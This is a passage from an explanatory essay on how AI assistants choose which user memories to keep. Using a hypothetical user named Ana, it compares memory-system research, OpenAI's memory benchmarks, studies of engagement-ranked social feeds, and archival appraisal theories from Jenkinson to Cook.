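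In this last stage, a memory gets full credit or blame if it came from a passage that the test's creators had marked as evidence for the question. Being retrieved along the way counts a tenth as much. Mem-T learned to write down the kind of information the creators had marked, and so beat earlier systems by up to 14.92%.

*MEM1* (2025), which trains a model to condense its memory as it works, acknowledges that such training assumes clear, checkable rewards, which many open-ended tasks don't have. An answer key can include the name of Andrew's second dog, but not whether to mention Ana's brother when she says she misses working at the hospital.

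### Keeping what would change the answer

All the rules so far depend on the memory itself or on a fixed set of questions. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description*, the mathematical proposal from May 2026, instead bases the choice on whether forgetting would make the assistant act worse. It borrows from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much a signal must lose when compressed to a given size, but defines the loss as a drop in the quality of decisions rather than in the accuracy of the record.

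The paper gives evidence that the usual approach misses this. On LoCoMo, the similarity between two descriptions barely predicted whether they called for the same evidence (rank correlation 0.103, where 1 is perfect). When similarity-based memory got a question wrong, 85% of the errors came from evidence that was missing or buried among other material.

The two versions of Ana who ask how to unwind after a terrible day can share a memory if one answer earns a high enough reward for both.

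| Answer | Used to drink heavily | Never did |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a glass of wine | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Suggest a walk | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suggesting wine scores 0.7 below the best answer for the first Ana. Suggesting a walk scores 0.1 below the best answer for the second Ana and no lower for the first. The walk is therefore the safest answer to give both, and if the designer accepts a loss of 0.1, the assistant can answer this question without remembering the drinking. Sometimes giving everyone a cautious answer means the assistant doesn't need to remember a sensitive fact.

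That conclusion depends on judging a shared answer by its worst case, as the paper does in its main theorems. A designer could minimize the average loss instead. If one user in fifty used to drink heavily, always suggesting wine gives an average loss of 0.014, and always suggesting a walk gives 0.098. The assistant would still forget about the drinking, but it would recommend wine to everybody. The mathematics works equally well for the worst case and the average, and choosing between them means deciding how far to protect a few people at a small loss to many.

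The method also has to learn the rewards. DeMem, the paper's system based on this idea, separates two histories only when the data show that they need different answers. In the theoretical version, it must try each answer many times in each situation to be sure, which is a bad way to learn, for example, that a user shouldn't be offered wine. In the conversation tests, the researchers instead checked for conflicting answers.

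### Judging memories by how things turned out

Simsek proposes a simpler way to learn from experience, published in April 2026. Each memory gets two counters, one for successes and one for failures. Whenever the assistant retrieves the memory and the task goes well, the first counter goes up, and when the task goes badly, the second does. Memory Worth is the proportion of successes:

Memory Worth = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

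A memory with no record starts at 0.5. Keeping both counts shows how much evidence there is, since a record of 80 successes out of 100 deserves more confidence than 8 out of 10, even though the ratio is the same. In a simulation with 100 memories of known usefulness, the ranking by Memory Worth correlated at 0.89 with the true ranking after 10,000 tasks.

That simulation picked memories at random, which real assistants don't do. Simsek stresses that the score records what a memory accompanies, not what it causes. When hard tasks called for particular memories, the score was negatively correlated with usefulness, at about −0.33, because the difficulty of the tasks lowered the scores of useful memories. Looking only at hard tasks raised the correlation to a weak 0.14. Useless memories can also score higher if they regularly appear alongside useful ones.

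The first problem would probably affect the memory about Ana's brother. An assistant would tend to retrieve it when she is grieving or worried about work, and those conversations may end badly whatever the assistant says. After enough of them, the memory would look harmful. The memory about her drinking raises a different problem. On the probabilities assumed earlier, recalling it would help or hurt her about once in eight years, so the counters would mostly record conversations that went well or badly for other reasons. The score can also become more accurate only if the assistant keeps retrieving the memory, so the assistant would have to make an unwelcome remark to learn that it was unwelcome.

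Someone also has to define success. A coding assistant can check whether a program runs, but after a conversation with Ana, the operator might count it as success if she gives a thumbs-up, finishes a task or returns the next day. Each measure would reward different memories.

### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI hasn't publicly tied ChatGPT's memory to a single formula of this kind, but it has published three criteria for it. Memory should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current. The company tests the first with requests that depend on a fact about the user, such as which camera accessories fit the equipment she owns. For the second, it can check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. For the third, it uses requests whose right answer changes with time, such as where to find dinner once a trip is over.

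The scores rose steeply across the system's three generations. The Decoder reported most of them. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* (2026) gives the 2025 score for preferences, and AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026) gives the 2024 score for staying current.

| Criterion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
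| Carry context forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements in things users want. A system that told a traveler about restaurants in Singapore weeks after she had flown home was failing by anyone's standard.

The criteria are weaker on what an assistant should leave out. A test that includes only requests that need a remembered fact can't penalize an assistant for mentioning that fact when it isn't needed. The second criterion partly covers this, because OpenAI counts "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference, but a user would say this only after the assistant had already brought Stan up. None of the three criteria measures whether the user would have wanted the memory kept, or whether it makes the assistant too ready to agree with her.

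An assistant could pass these tests and still serve Ana badly. A dangerously short answer about her blood-pressure drug would count as following her preference. There is no correct way to update the memory of her two weeks of wanting to quit, so a test has nothing to check. And in a plain success rate, forgetting which camera someone owns counts as much as forgetting which medicine she takes.

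## Salience and importance: what recommender systems show

Designers who don't want to weigh every memory themselves could rank memories by the user's behavior. Whatever Ana talks about most, and most recently, is presumably on her mind. In October 2025 OpenAI began ranking ChatGPT's saved memories this way for Plus and Pro subscribers. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget*, which memories stayed "top of mind" depended on how recently and how often the user had mentioned them. A week of questions about toddler sleep schedules would move that topic above a sourdough starter last mentioned in June. The ranking deleted no memories, and users could change it by hand.

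Counting mentions measures a topic's *salience* (how strongly it draws attention), not its importance (how much it matters). The two probably coincide for the parent of a sleepless toddler, but they don't for Ana, who complained about her job for two weeks and mentioned her brother's death once.

A system that tries to give people what they want could aim at any of three things:

- What she attends to, which shows in what she clicks on, lingers over or keeps bringing up. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior a *revealed preference*.
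- What she says she wants, or her *stated preference*.
- What she would endorse on informed reflection, or her *considered preference*.

During those two weeks, Ana's behavior suggested that she wanted to talk about quitting. She says she wants short answers, and on reflection she would probably make an exception for questions about her blood-pressure drug, but she has never said so. Software can record what she does and says, but it has to estimate what she would think on reflection.

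Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in people's feeds, have long relied mainly on users' behavior. Researchers have studied the results and shown when behavior is a good guide.

### Two selves, one history

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been glad to have more, but the host would have seen the same nearly empty bowl.

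Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item in the feed appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. When it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay by comparing what the feed still offers with other uses of the time. The platform's data is a single history that doesn't show which self made each choice.

Four quantities determine what happens:

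- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The paper calls this "moreishness".

As long as the user visits at all, the model gives these averages:

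session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The terms with *q* cover the items she is glad to have seen, and the terms with *p* cover those she keeps scrolling through after her reflective self wants to stop. She loses *W* on each of these extra items and gains nothing from it.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.8, and nothing appeals to the impulsive self. The platform then tries two changes.

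| Content | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer (*q* = 0.833) | 6 items | 3.0 |
| More moreish (*p* = 0.5) | 6 items | 1.5 |

Both changes lengthen the session by one item, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. Recording a million more sessions would only make the platform's estimate of the average, six items, more precise. If the platform kept making the content more moreish, it would see engagement rise steadily to 7.5 items per session, at which point the net benefit would be zero. Beyond that, the user's reflective self would stop visiting.

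The model assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on advertising. A browser plugin built to help users would have the same problem if it re-ranked the feed from the same history. If more tempting content is also more valuable, increasing its moreishness can help the user up to a point and harm her beyond it.

In the model, the reflective self's preferences count as the person's real ones, and someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos might reasonably object. But even a person who gives both selves equal weight can't tell from session length which of them the platform is serving. Kleinberg and colleagues show how a platform might use even a small amount of additional evidence, and the obvious way to get some is to ask people what they want.

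### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed for 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, repost, linger or engage in some other way. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

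People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry people will see angry posts even in a chronological list. Comparing the ranked list with the chronological one shows what the ranking adds.

Overall, participants rated the tweets chosen by the ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological list. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking.

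Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them (by 0.17).

The experiment suggests that engagement is a weak guide to what people say they want, though it doesn't show that ranking by engagement generally gives them what they don't want. Judged by those stated preferences, the engagement ranking did barely better than time order across all tweets and worse on political tweets, where a post can hold someone's attention by annoying them.

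The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same set of about twenty tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same.

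People who choose a more agreeable feed may still think, on reflection, that they ought to hear from the other side, so a stated preference can also differ from a considered one. The researchers found a partial remedy in ranking the less hostile tweet higher when two tweets had the same score. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. They had only twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already selected about half of them. A real platform could choose from far more, so a feed built from stated preferences might look quite different in practice.

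### What happens when the ranking changes

Later studies also find that engagement and values can diverge, but whether they do depends on the person and the kind of engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values of 715 American X users, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's algorithm amplified correlated at −0.15 with users' own, so on average it promoted posts that fitted their values less well. In a second study, the mismatch remained for Democrats, but the amplified values matched Republicans' own very slightly.

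The users' actions suggest why. Users tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but their replies didn't follow this pattern, particularly among Democrats. This is probably because people often reply to argue, and an angry reply is poor evidence that someone wants more of the same. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The result therefore depends heavily on which behavior the designer counts.

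In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of replacing social media platforms' usual rankings. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people assigned to one of five alternatives, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. They analyzed data from 9,386 people in all. Some alternatives ranked constructive posts higher, and others added news or posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.

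Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X, had found a shift of similar size. In the six-month study, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so X's own ranking wasn't the best available at holding attention.

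People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. They may have been good for society, but they reflected the researchers' idea of what was worth seeing. Some users could likewise be less satisfied with an assistant if the designers of its memory replaced salience with their own view of what is important in a user's life.

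### How a feed produces its own evidence

A ranking that learns from clicks has a further problem because people can't click on posts they haven't seen. Posts near the top get clicks, which lead the system to show similar posts again, while posts further down get few, even if people would have liked them. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output becomes the evidence for its next decision.

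Epstein and colleagues think such a loop could explain their results. If Democrats reply to posts they object to, the algorithm will show them more of these posts, which will draw more replies. The team calls this a "flywheel" and says researchers still need to test whether it causes the mismatch.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence of a related effect. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people more likely to follow conservative political activists, but switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one made no significant difference to whom they followed.

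The researchers' explanation is that people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced to them. Those accounts then appear in the chronological feed, so the algorithm's influence lasts after someone turns it off. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Following an account is a deliberate act, and Milli and colleagues used it as their baseline for what people choose for themselves. They acknowledge that rankings shape which accounts people follow over time. If so, the record of a person's choices partly reflects what the software has shown her.

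### From posts to memories

Ranking memories by how recently and how often a user mentions them uses mentions much as a feed uses clicks. OpenAI's help page still lists automatic prioritization among the possible controls for saved memories. A post about the newer memory system, in the OpenAI user forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, cites an OpenAI help article for the same two factors, recency and frequency.

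Counting mentions has the same weakness as measuring session length, because different causes can produce the same number. Ana might have kept mentioning her job because she wanted help finding another one, or because complaining was a relief. People also have good reasons to mention important things only once. A death may be hard to talk about, and someone who has told an assistant about a penicillin allergy may reasonably expect not to have to repeat it.

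The feedback loop also carries over to assistant memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said that she likes Thai food. The next time she asks what to have for lunch, ChatGPT may take this into account. Suppose it suggests a green curry, and she later says it was delicious. She has now mentioned Thai food twice, the second time partly because the assistant suggested it.

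A remembered dislike can last because nothing prompts the user to correct it. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes asking once for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, after which ChatGPT remembered that the reporter didn't care for them. That may well be true, but if a user had only run out of lentils that week, later meal plans would leave them out too, and the user might never have a reason to mention liking them.

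An invented example illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose that over the coming year Ana, left to herself, would bring up her job and her brother equally often, each in 2 of every 100 chats. Because of those two weeks of complaints, the assistant ranks her job higher and brings it up in another 20 of every 100, and she responds in half of those. She has then talked about her job in 12 chats and her brother in 2, so judging by her mentions, the job would seem to be on her mind six times as much.

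In some of those ten extra chats, she might have said, "I've stopped thinking about that." Software that only counted mentions would treat this as further interest, much as X's ranking may respond to an angry reply by showing similar posts.

Engineers sometimes build such a loop deliberately. *MAPLE* (2026) describes an assistant in which stored memories shape the answer, and a learning component uses the user's reaction to write new memories. Each conversation is meant to improve the assistant's understanding of the user. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that the same dependence makes memory "both powerful and brittle", since one bad entry can affect many later steps.

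The loop can correct a mistake or entrench it, depending on what the software does with the user's reaction. If the user says "I've stopped thinking about that" and the software puts the memory in the past tense, the loop has worked as intended.

A designer could also count only the mentions that the user starts. In the example, Ana's job and her brother would then be tied again at 2 each. The assistant would still have some influence, because a user it has reminded about her job all spring may start bringing it up herself, much as people on X kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them.

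### Where an assistant differs from a feed

A feed has far more to choose from than a memory system does. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million people use Twitter each day and create around 400 million posts, and each person reads a few hundred of them. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to a party host who can engineer chips to make guests eat as many as possible. Memory curation mostly selects from what Ana has told the assistant, so it has no endless supply of more tempting material. But space in the context is still limited, and the ranking affects which of her memories are included.

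An assistant also needs only one person's behavior to rank its memories of that person. This could be an advantage, because Epstein and colleagues found that users' own likes and reposts matched their values better than platform-wide engagement did. But one person provides much less evidence. Two bad weeks can make up a large share of what an assistant knows about someone, but they would have little effect on data from millions of users.

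The most striking result of the two-selves model, in which engagement rises until the user quits, is less likely to carry over because it requires a platform that keeps adjusting its content to make sessions longer. The two factors reported for ChatGPT's ranking include no such target. A company could create one by training its memory software to keep whatever brought users back the next day, and the problem would then return. The feedback loop can occur without a target, as in the example of Ana's job, where the assistant just followed a fixed rule.

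The biggest difference is that users can tell an assistant what they want. ChatGPT's memory summary lets them give instructions about which topics to bring up and when. Where the option is available, they can also mark a source that contributed to an answer as relevant or not. This rating is closer to the question Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet than to a click, because the user is judging a particular use of a memory.

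*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) notes that questionnaires reflect people's preferences more accurately than their behavior does, but produce much less data. Conversation may be a better way to collect people's judgments. In the experiment *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time, with no preference in 23% of cases. When people filled in a structured form instead, they preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, a difference too small to show a reliable preference. An assistant can hold such an interview at any time and ask what the user meant.

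Conversation also contains evidence that a click lacks. If Ana writes, "I keep going on about this job and I wish I could stop," she has described both her habit and her wish to end it. A language model can identify both, but software that ranked memories only by recency and frequency would count the sentence as another mention of her job.

Ranking memories by recency and frequency particularly disadvantages stated wishes, because people tend to state them once. Suppose Ana tells the assistant, "Don't bring up my job unless I do." Unless the software treats instructions separately from other memories, this one will drop in the ranking as she talks about other things, and the assistant may stop taking it into account. OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything that ChatGPT should always keep in mind. But the 2025 feature ranks saved memories by recency and frequency, so Ana might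 have to move her instruction back up by hand.

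## Appraisal: how archivists justify keeping and destroying records

Ranking memories by how often they are mentioned doesn't settle whom they are for. Archivists have argued about that question for about a century, because governments and companies produce far more records than any archive can hold. *Appraisal* is the archivist's decision about which records have enough value to keep. Duranti (1994), in *The Concept of Appraisal and Archival Theory*, adds that appraisal determines what kind of value a record has and how long that value lasts.

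A tax file may be valuable to the office that made it or to a future historian, and an archivist who keeps it should be able to say which. The main theories of appraisal differ on which kind of value justifies keeping a record, so applying them to Ana would leave the assistant with quite different memories of her.

### Why archivists had to choose

In *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, Tschan (2002) reports that the First World War alone produced about as many British records as the Public Record Office, the national archive, then held in total, and that the American government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history. Significant records were often hard to find among trivial ones. By 1940, according to Fishbein, American appraisers had turned from conserving records to disposing of them.

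In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, Schellenberg (1956) argued for destroying some records because no government can afford to store them all, and scholars couldn't find their way through them if one did. He called careful destruction a service to scholarship, and warned that any scholar with a little ingenuity can justify keeping almost any record. For much the same reasons, AI assistants can't use every past chat.

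Appraisal used to take a lot of expert labor. To appraise 65,000 cubic feet of old government accounts, the US National Archives consulted its own specialists and then outside experts in military history, western history and public administration. Schellenberg thought no technique could make such decisions mechanical. OpenAI is now trying to automate a version of them. A language model can apply vague standards with little human labor, which no filing system could do in 1956, but someone still has to choose the standards.

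### The creator decides

Hilary Jenkinson, the leading English archivist of the early twentieth century, thought archivists shouldn't choose which records to keep. As Tschan explains, Jenkinson trusted records because people had made them to get business done and kept them for their own information, with no thought of historians. An archivist who later picked out the important ones would bring in personal bias, and nobody can predict what future historians will want. So the office that made the records should decide what to keep, for its own reasons. On this view a document survives because "someone decided to stick it into a file rather than the bin", and the archivist's job is to preserve whatever the office hands over.

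This puts a lot of trust in the office. From the 1950s, British government departments reviewed their own files under a system that followed Jenkinson's principle. Stuckey (2004), in *Western Theories of Appraisal*, objects that such a system lets officials destroy valuable records for any reason, so powerful people can shape the account of what they did. Hans Booms, who worked with many such officials at the German Federal Archives, was also wary of their advice. In *Uberlieferungsbildung*, he recalls that some timid officials would have destroyed everything they had been involved in, while others wanted to keep it all.

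Under Jenkinson's rule, if Ana counts as the creator, the assistant should keep only what she sets aside for her own use. She would probably save only her preference for short answers. ChatGPT works this way when a user tells it to remember something. But a conversation has two parties, and if the company also counts as a creator, the rule would let it keep whatever suits its business.

Jenkinson trusted records whose makers weren't thinking of later readers, but a user who dictates a memory is thinking of one. If Ana tells the assistant to remember that she eats healthily, her statement is a good guide to how she wants to be treated but weaker evidence of what she eats.

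### Keep what later users will need

Schellenberg gave archivists the choice of which records to keep and told them to think about later users. He said a record has *primary value* for the office that made it and *secondary value* for everyone else, and that archives keep records for their secondary value. Secondary value is *evidential* when a record helps people understand how the office was organized and what it did, and *informational* when it helps them learn about the people, things and events the office dealt with.

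For informational value, Schellenberg proposed tests of uniqueness, form and importance. A record is unique if no other source has the same information in as complete and usable a state. Its form is good if it concentrates many facts and people can read it easily. Archivists can check both against the facts. Importance is harder to judge. Schellenberg asked who can say whether a record is important, "and for what purpose, and to whom?" He told archivists to apply that test last.

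The uniqueness test favors information that appears only once, which a ranking by number of mentions would place low. Ana asks for short answers in almost every chat, so an archivist could keep one copy of the request and discard the rest. She mentioned her brother and her drinking only once each, so deleting those chats would lose the information. Both remarks might also help with later questions about a career or a medicine. An archivist following Schellenberg would probably keep them, along with the request for short answers and the exchange about the supplement. The archivist would probably discard the two weeks of complaints, since few later questions would depend on them.

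Schellenberg weighed the usefulness of records against the cost of storage and the patience of scholars. None of his three tests covers harm to the person a record describes. Designers who reward a memory for helping with later questions take much the same approach, and their method also omits this harm.

In *How Goes it with Appraisal?*, Eastwood says that an archivist who appraises a document is forecasting whether it will be of use "for these specified purposes". A rule to keep whatever is "useful" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the purposes.

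Later users also want incompatible things. Wickman, in *Bright Specimens for the Curious*, describes how Australian archivists thinned out immigration files by sampling, with help from a demographer. A sample can serve a demographer well, but another researcher, David Sissons, complained that the sampling had left him without the file on the only case in which a court had established that a Japanese woman stowaway had landed illegally. Likewise, a system that kept one in ten of Ana's chats at random would have a 90% chance of losing the one that mentions her brother's death and almost no chance of losing all record of her wish for short answers.

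### Use the values of the time

Booms argued that archivists bring their ideas of value to records rather than finding value in them, and that they mostly absorb those ideas from the society around them. From the 1920s to the 1940s, German archivists relied on their intuition about what mattered to the state and the nation. Some eventually recognized that these "self-evident" values were the political values of the ruling class. Others hoped to serve future historians, but Booms thought archivists couldn't foresee what those historians would need.

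Booms (1972), in *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage*, proposed judging records by the values of people alive when officials created them. Archivists would study the published opinion of the period, work out which events people then considered significant, and keep the records that best documented those events. Archivists can't undo a selection, so he wanted a standard that wouldn't change with their own times. He also thought public opinion could justify an archive's choices much as it justifies a government's, provided people were free to form it.

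The proviso mattered in East Germany. West German archivists never used Booms's plan, but East German archivists, who had attacked him for years, adopted it under another name. They completed their version in 1984 and classified it. Without a free press to consult, they filled it with party slogans and directives. Records kept from the late 1980s were supposed to show that socialism had reached its highest stage, although the economy was close to ruin. In 1991 the East German archivists admitted to Booms that they had never used the plan to appraise a file.

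An assistant can have this problem on a small scale. If it learns what matters to Ana from conversations it has steered, it may mistake its own influence for her priorities, as an archivist who relies on a state newspaper may mistake the government's views for public opinion.

By Booms's standard, the assistant should keep what mattered to Ana when she said it. That would include her job, which mattered most for two weeks, her brother's death, which had changed her career, and her disagreement with the assistant about the supplement. It would probably drop her preference for short answers, which isn't really an event, and her drinking, which she mentioned only in passing. Booms also let archivists use hindsight to identify developments that had led nowhere, so the assistant might reduce the job to one line. The resulting memory would be useful for writing a short biography of Ana, but she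 would have to repeat her request for short answers every morning.

The 2023 scoring formula partly resembles this approach because it fixes a memory's importance when the memory enters the store. But the formula relies on a language model to decide how important the event was, while Booms thought the people who lived through it should decide.

### Plan the record in advance

Samuels (1986), in *Who Controls the Past*, started from what was missing. Archivists had usually surveyed the available records and selected from them. Samuels, the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a "documentation strategy", which has four steps:

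1. Choose a topic and set its limits.
2. Find a permanent base for the work and appoint advisers who represent the people who create and use the records.
3. Work out what information an adequate account would need, and compare it with what exists.
4. Select the records and decide where each should go.

Samuels wrote that "the concern is less what does exist than what should exist." Archivists following a strategy for digital computers might document every first-generation machine but only key machines from later generations. Archivists can also fill gaps by having new records made, as the American Institute of Physics did when it interviewed physicists.

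Samuels conceded that planners choose topics by today's values. Booms worried instead that documents gathered around a topic are useful only for answering the questions the planners had in mind.

If the plan for Ana's assistant covered her health and how she likes it to answer, the assistant would keep its notes on her preference for short answers, her supplement and her drinking. It would also ask which blood-pressure drug she takes, because she has mentioned one without naming it. The plan would not cover her brother or her job, however much they matter to her.

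Fixed category lists, such as Mem0's custom instructions and Claude's default exclusions, resemble this approach. But Samuels also wanted the people who created and used the records to help draw up the strategy and to revise it as conditions changed.

### Study functions before documents

Terry Cook, a Canadian archivist, changed the order in which archivists appraise records. In *macroappraisal*, they first study what an institution does, which of its functions matter most and how citizens deal with it, and then look at documents. As Stuckey describes the method, they ask why officials created a set of records before asking what it contains or who might use it.

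Canada's national archives introduced macroappraisal in 1991, and Cook directed the program for government records from 1993 to 1998. Archivists there still draw on the method, according to Library and Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*. The justification, in a passage quoted in the Society of American Archivists' glossary, is that archivists should look for society's values in the dealings between citizens and the state, instead of taking orders from the state or following fashions among historians.

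Eastwood doubts that anyone can appraise for society as a whole. People value records according to their own interests, which differ, so an archivist who claims to speak for everybody is favoring a fixed idea of what is valuable. Eastwood would rather appraise for each institution, so that it has the memory it needs to carry on.

For Ana, macroappraisal would begin with what she uses the assistant for. Suppose she mostly uses it for emails and questions about her health. Her preference for short answers affects nearly all of these conversations, so the assistant would keep it. The supplement exchange is the closest her record comes to a citizen disputing an official decision, so the assistant should keep her belief and the correction together. She mentioned her brother and her drinking in passing, so the assistant would delete those details.

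Whether the assistant kept the two weeks of complaints would depend on whether listening to complaints is one of its functions. Some users would say it is the main one. A designer who follows Cook therefore has to decide what the assistant is for before deciding what it should remember. Claude's separate project memories are a modest step in this direction because they tie each memory to the work that produced it.

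### Whether archivists should assign value at all

Duranti questions whether assigning value belongs in archival theory. She complains that archivists keep calling appraisal necessary, as if that made it legitimate. The tradition she defends goes back to Roman law, in which a document preserved a lasting memory of an act, and people could trust it because a public office had kept it. European theorists concluded, in Stuckey's summary, that all the documents in an archive are inherently equal in value. On this view, an outsider who keeps some and discards others changes the meaning of the whole.

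Early offices didn't keep every piece of paper. Duranti describes a routine in which summaries gradually replaced detailed documents, and complete documents replaced notes and sketches. "No evaluation was involved, and therefore no appraisal," she writes. Every fact still left a trace in proportion to its effects at the time.

If Duranti is right, people can select records without making a value judgment, and consolidation might be an example, since an assistant also routinely replaces detailed chats with summaries. But a Roman clerk summarized for an office whose business determined what a summary needed to include. A model that shortens "left nursing after her brother's death" to "former nurse" has only its training and instructions to guide it. The people who designed the clerk's routine had also decided which details the office could do without. Duranti's example therefore moves the value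 judgment from the individual document to the routine, where it usually lies in an assistant too.

An assistant that followed this tradition strictly would keep some trace of everything Ana said.

### Six memories of Ana

| Approach | Short answers | Brother's death | Supplement | Wanting to quit | Past drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator decides | Keep | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Later usefulness | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop | Keep |
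| Values of the time | Drop | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Plan in advance | Keep | Drop | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Functions first | Keep | Drop | Keep | Depends | Drop |
| No appraisal | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Another archivist might fill in some of these cells differently. For example, a plan that included family would keep the disclosure about the brother. But it would be hard to make the rows agree, and in the current table no disclosure gets the same verdict under all six.

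The rows differ in whose purposes Ana's record should serve, not in any fact about her. This strongly supports the claim that choosing what to keep is a value judgment. Specialists haven't settled the disagreement either. Stuckey quotes Eastwood's 1992 remark that archivists still had no generally accepted theory of appraisal.

### Whose lives go unrecorded

Critics of appraisal ask whom the people choosing records tend to overlook. Wickman notes that some social historians argue archives perpetuate elites when institutions select their own records. Portia Robinson, a historian of convict society in New South Wales, wanted to get past what the people in power believed and wrote down. One of her sources was a victualling list from 1788, which recorded who received food. An office that made such a routine record today might throw it away within a year.

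Choosing records for researchers doesn't necessarily help. In 1974 Gerald Ham, then president of the Society of American Archivists, complained that archives too often reflected narrow research interests "rather than the broad spectrum of human experience". Schellenberg himself thought that one person's records mattered on their own only if the person was important, but he recognized that an archivist can't know which of the millions of people now in the files will become notable.

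An assistant starts a record for everyone who uses it with memory turned on, so it is more likely to miss parts of people's lives than to leave people out entirely. With the extraction prompt that skips questions, an assistant would save little about a user who mostly asks them. The categories in ChatGPT's profile might not suit the life of someone who spends her days caring for a parent. Designers could look for these gaps the way Samuels suggested, by working out what an adequate record would contain for different kinds of users and comparing that with what the software kept.

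### How far the comparison holds

An archive has many readers, who can return to the same documents and argue about them for generations. An AI assistant's memory has one main reader, a language model, which uses the records when dealing with the person they describe. If the assistant keeps a trivial remark, it may bring it up at an unwelcome moment, whereas a trivial letter in an archive wastes some shelf space. Memory curation should therefore give much more weight to harm to the person described than most of these theories do.

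In other ways the assistant's job is easier. It can ask Ana what she wants, whereas archivists can't consult future historians, and she is likely to notice some of its mistakes within days. It also doesn't have to predict whether she will become notable, because its memories only need to be useful to her.

Schellenberg thought complete consistency between archives was undesirable, because when archivists judge differently, one archive may preserve what another discards. A company that applies the same selection rule to every user loses this protection. If the rule tends to drop bereavements, it will do so for many people.

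The archival profession also expects archivists to explain their decisions. Canadian archivists write appraisal reports to support decisions about government records, using the national archives' published method. Booms originally wanted an advisory board to review each plan before it was published. Public bodies may also be subject to retention schedules, notice requirements and lawsuits over the destruction of records.

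But archivists' accountability has limits too. When Wickman wrote, Australians could appeal if the National Archives refused them access to a record, but not if it had authorized the record's destruction. The law also didn't require the Archives to explain why it had authorized the destruction. Booms himself stopped believing that the public would ever debate an appraisal plan with much passion.

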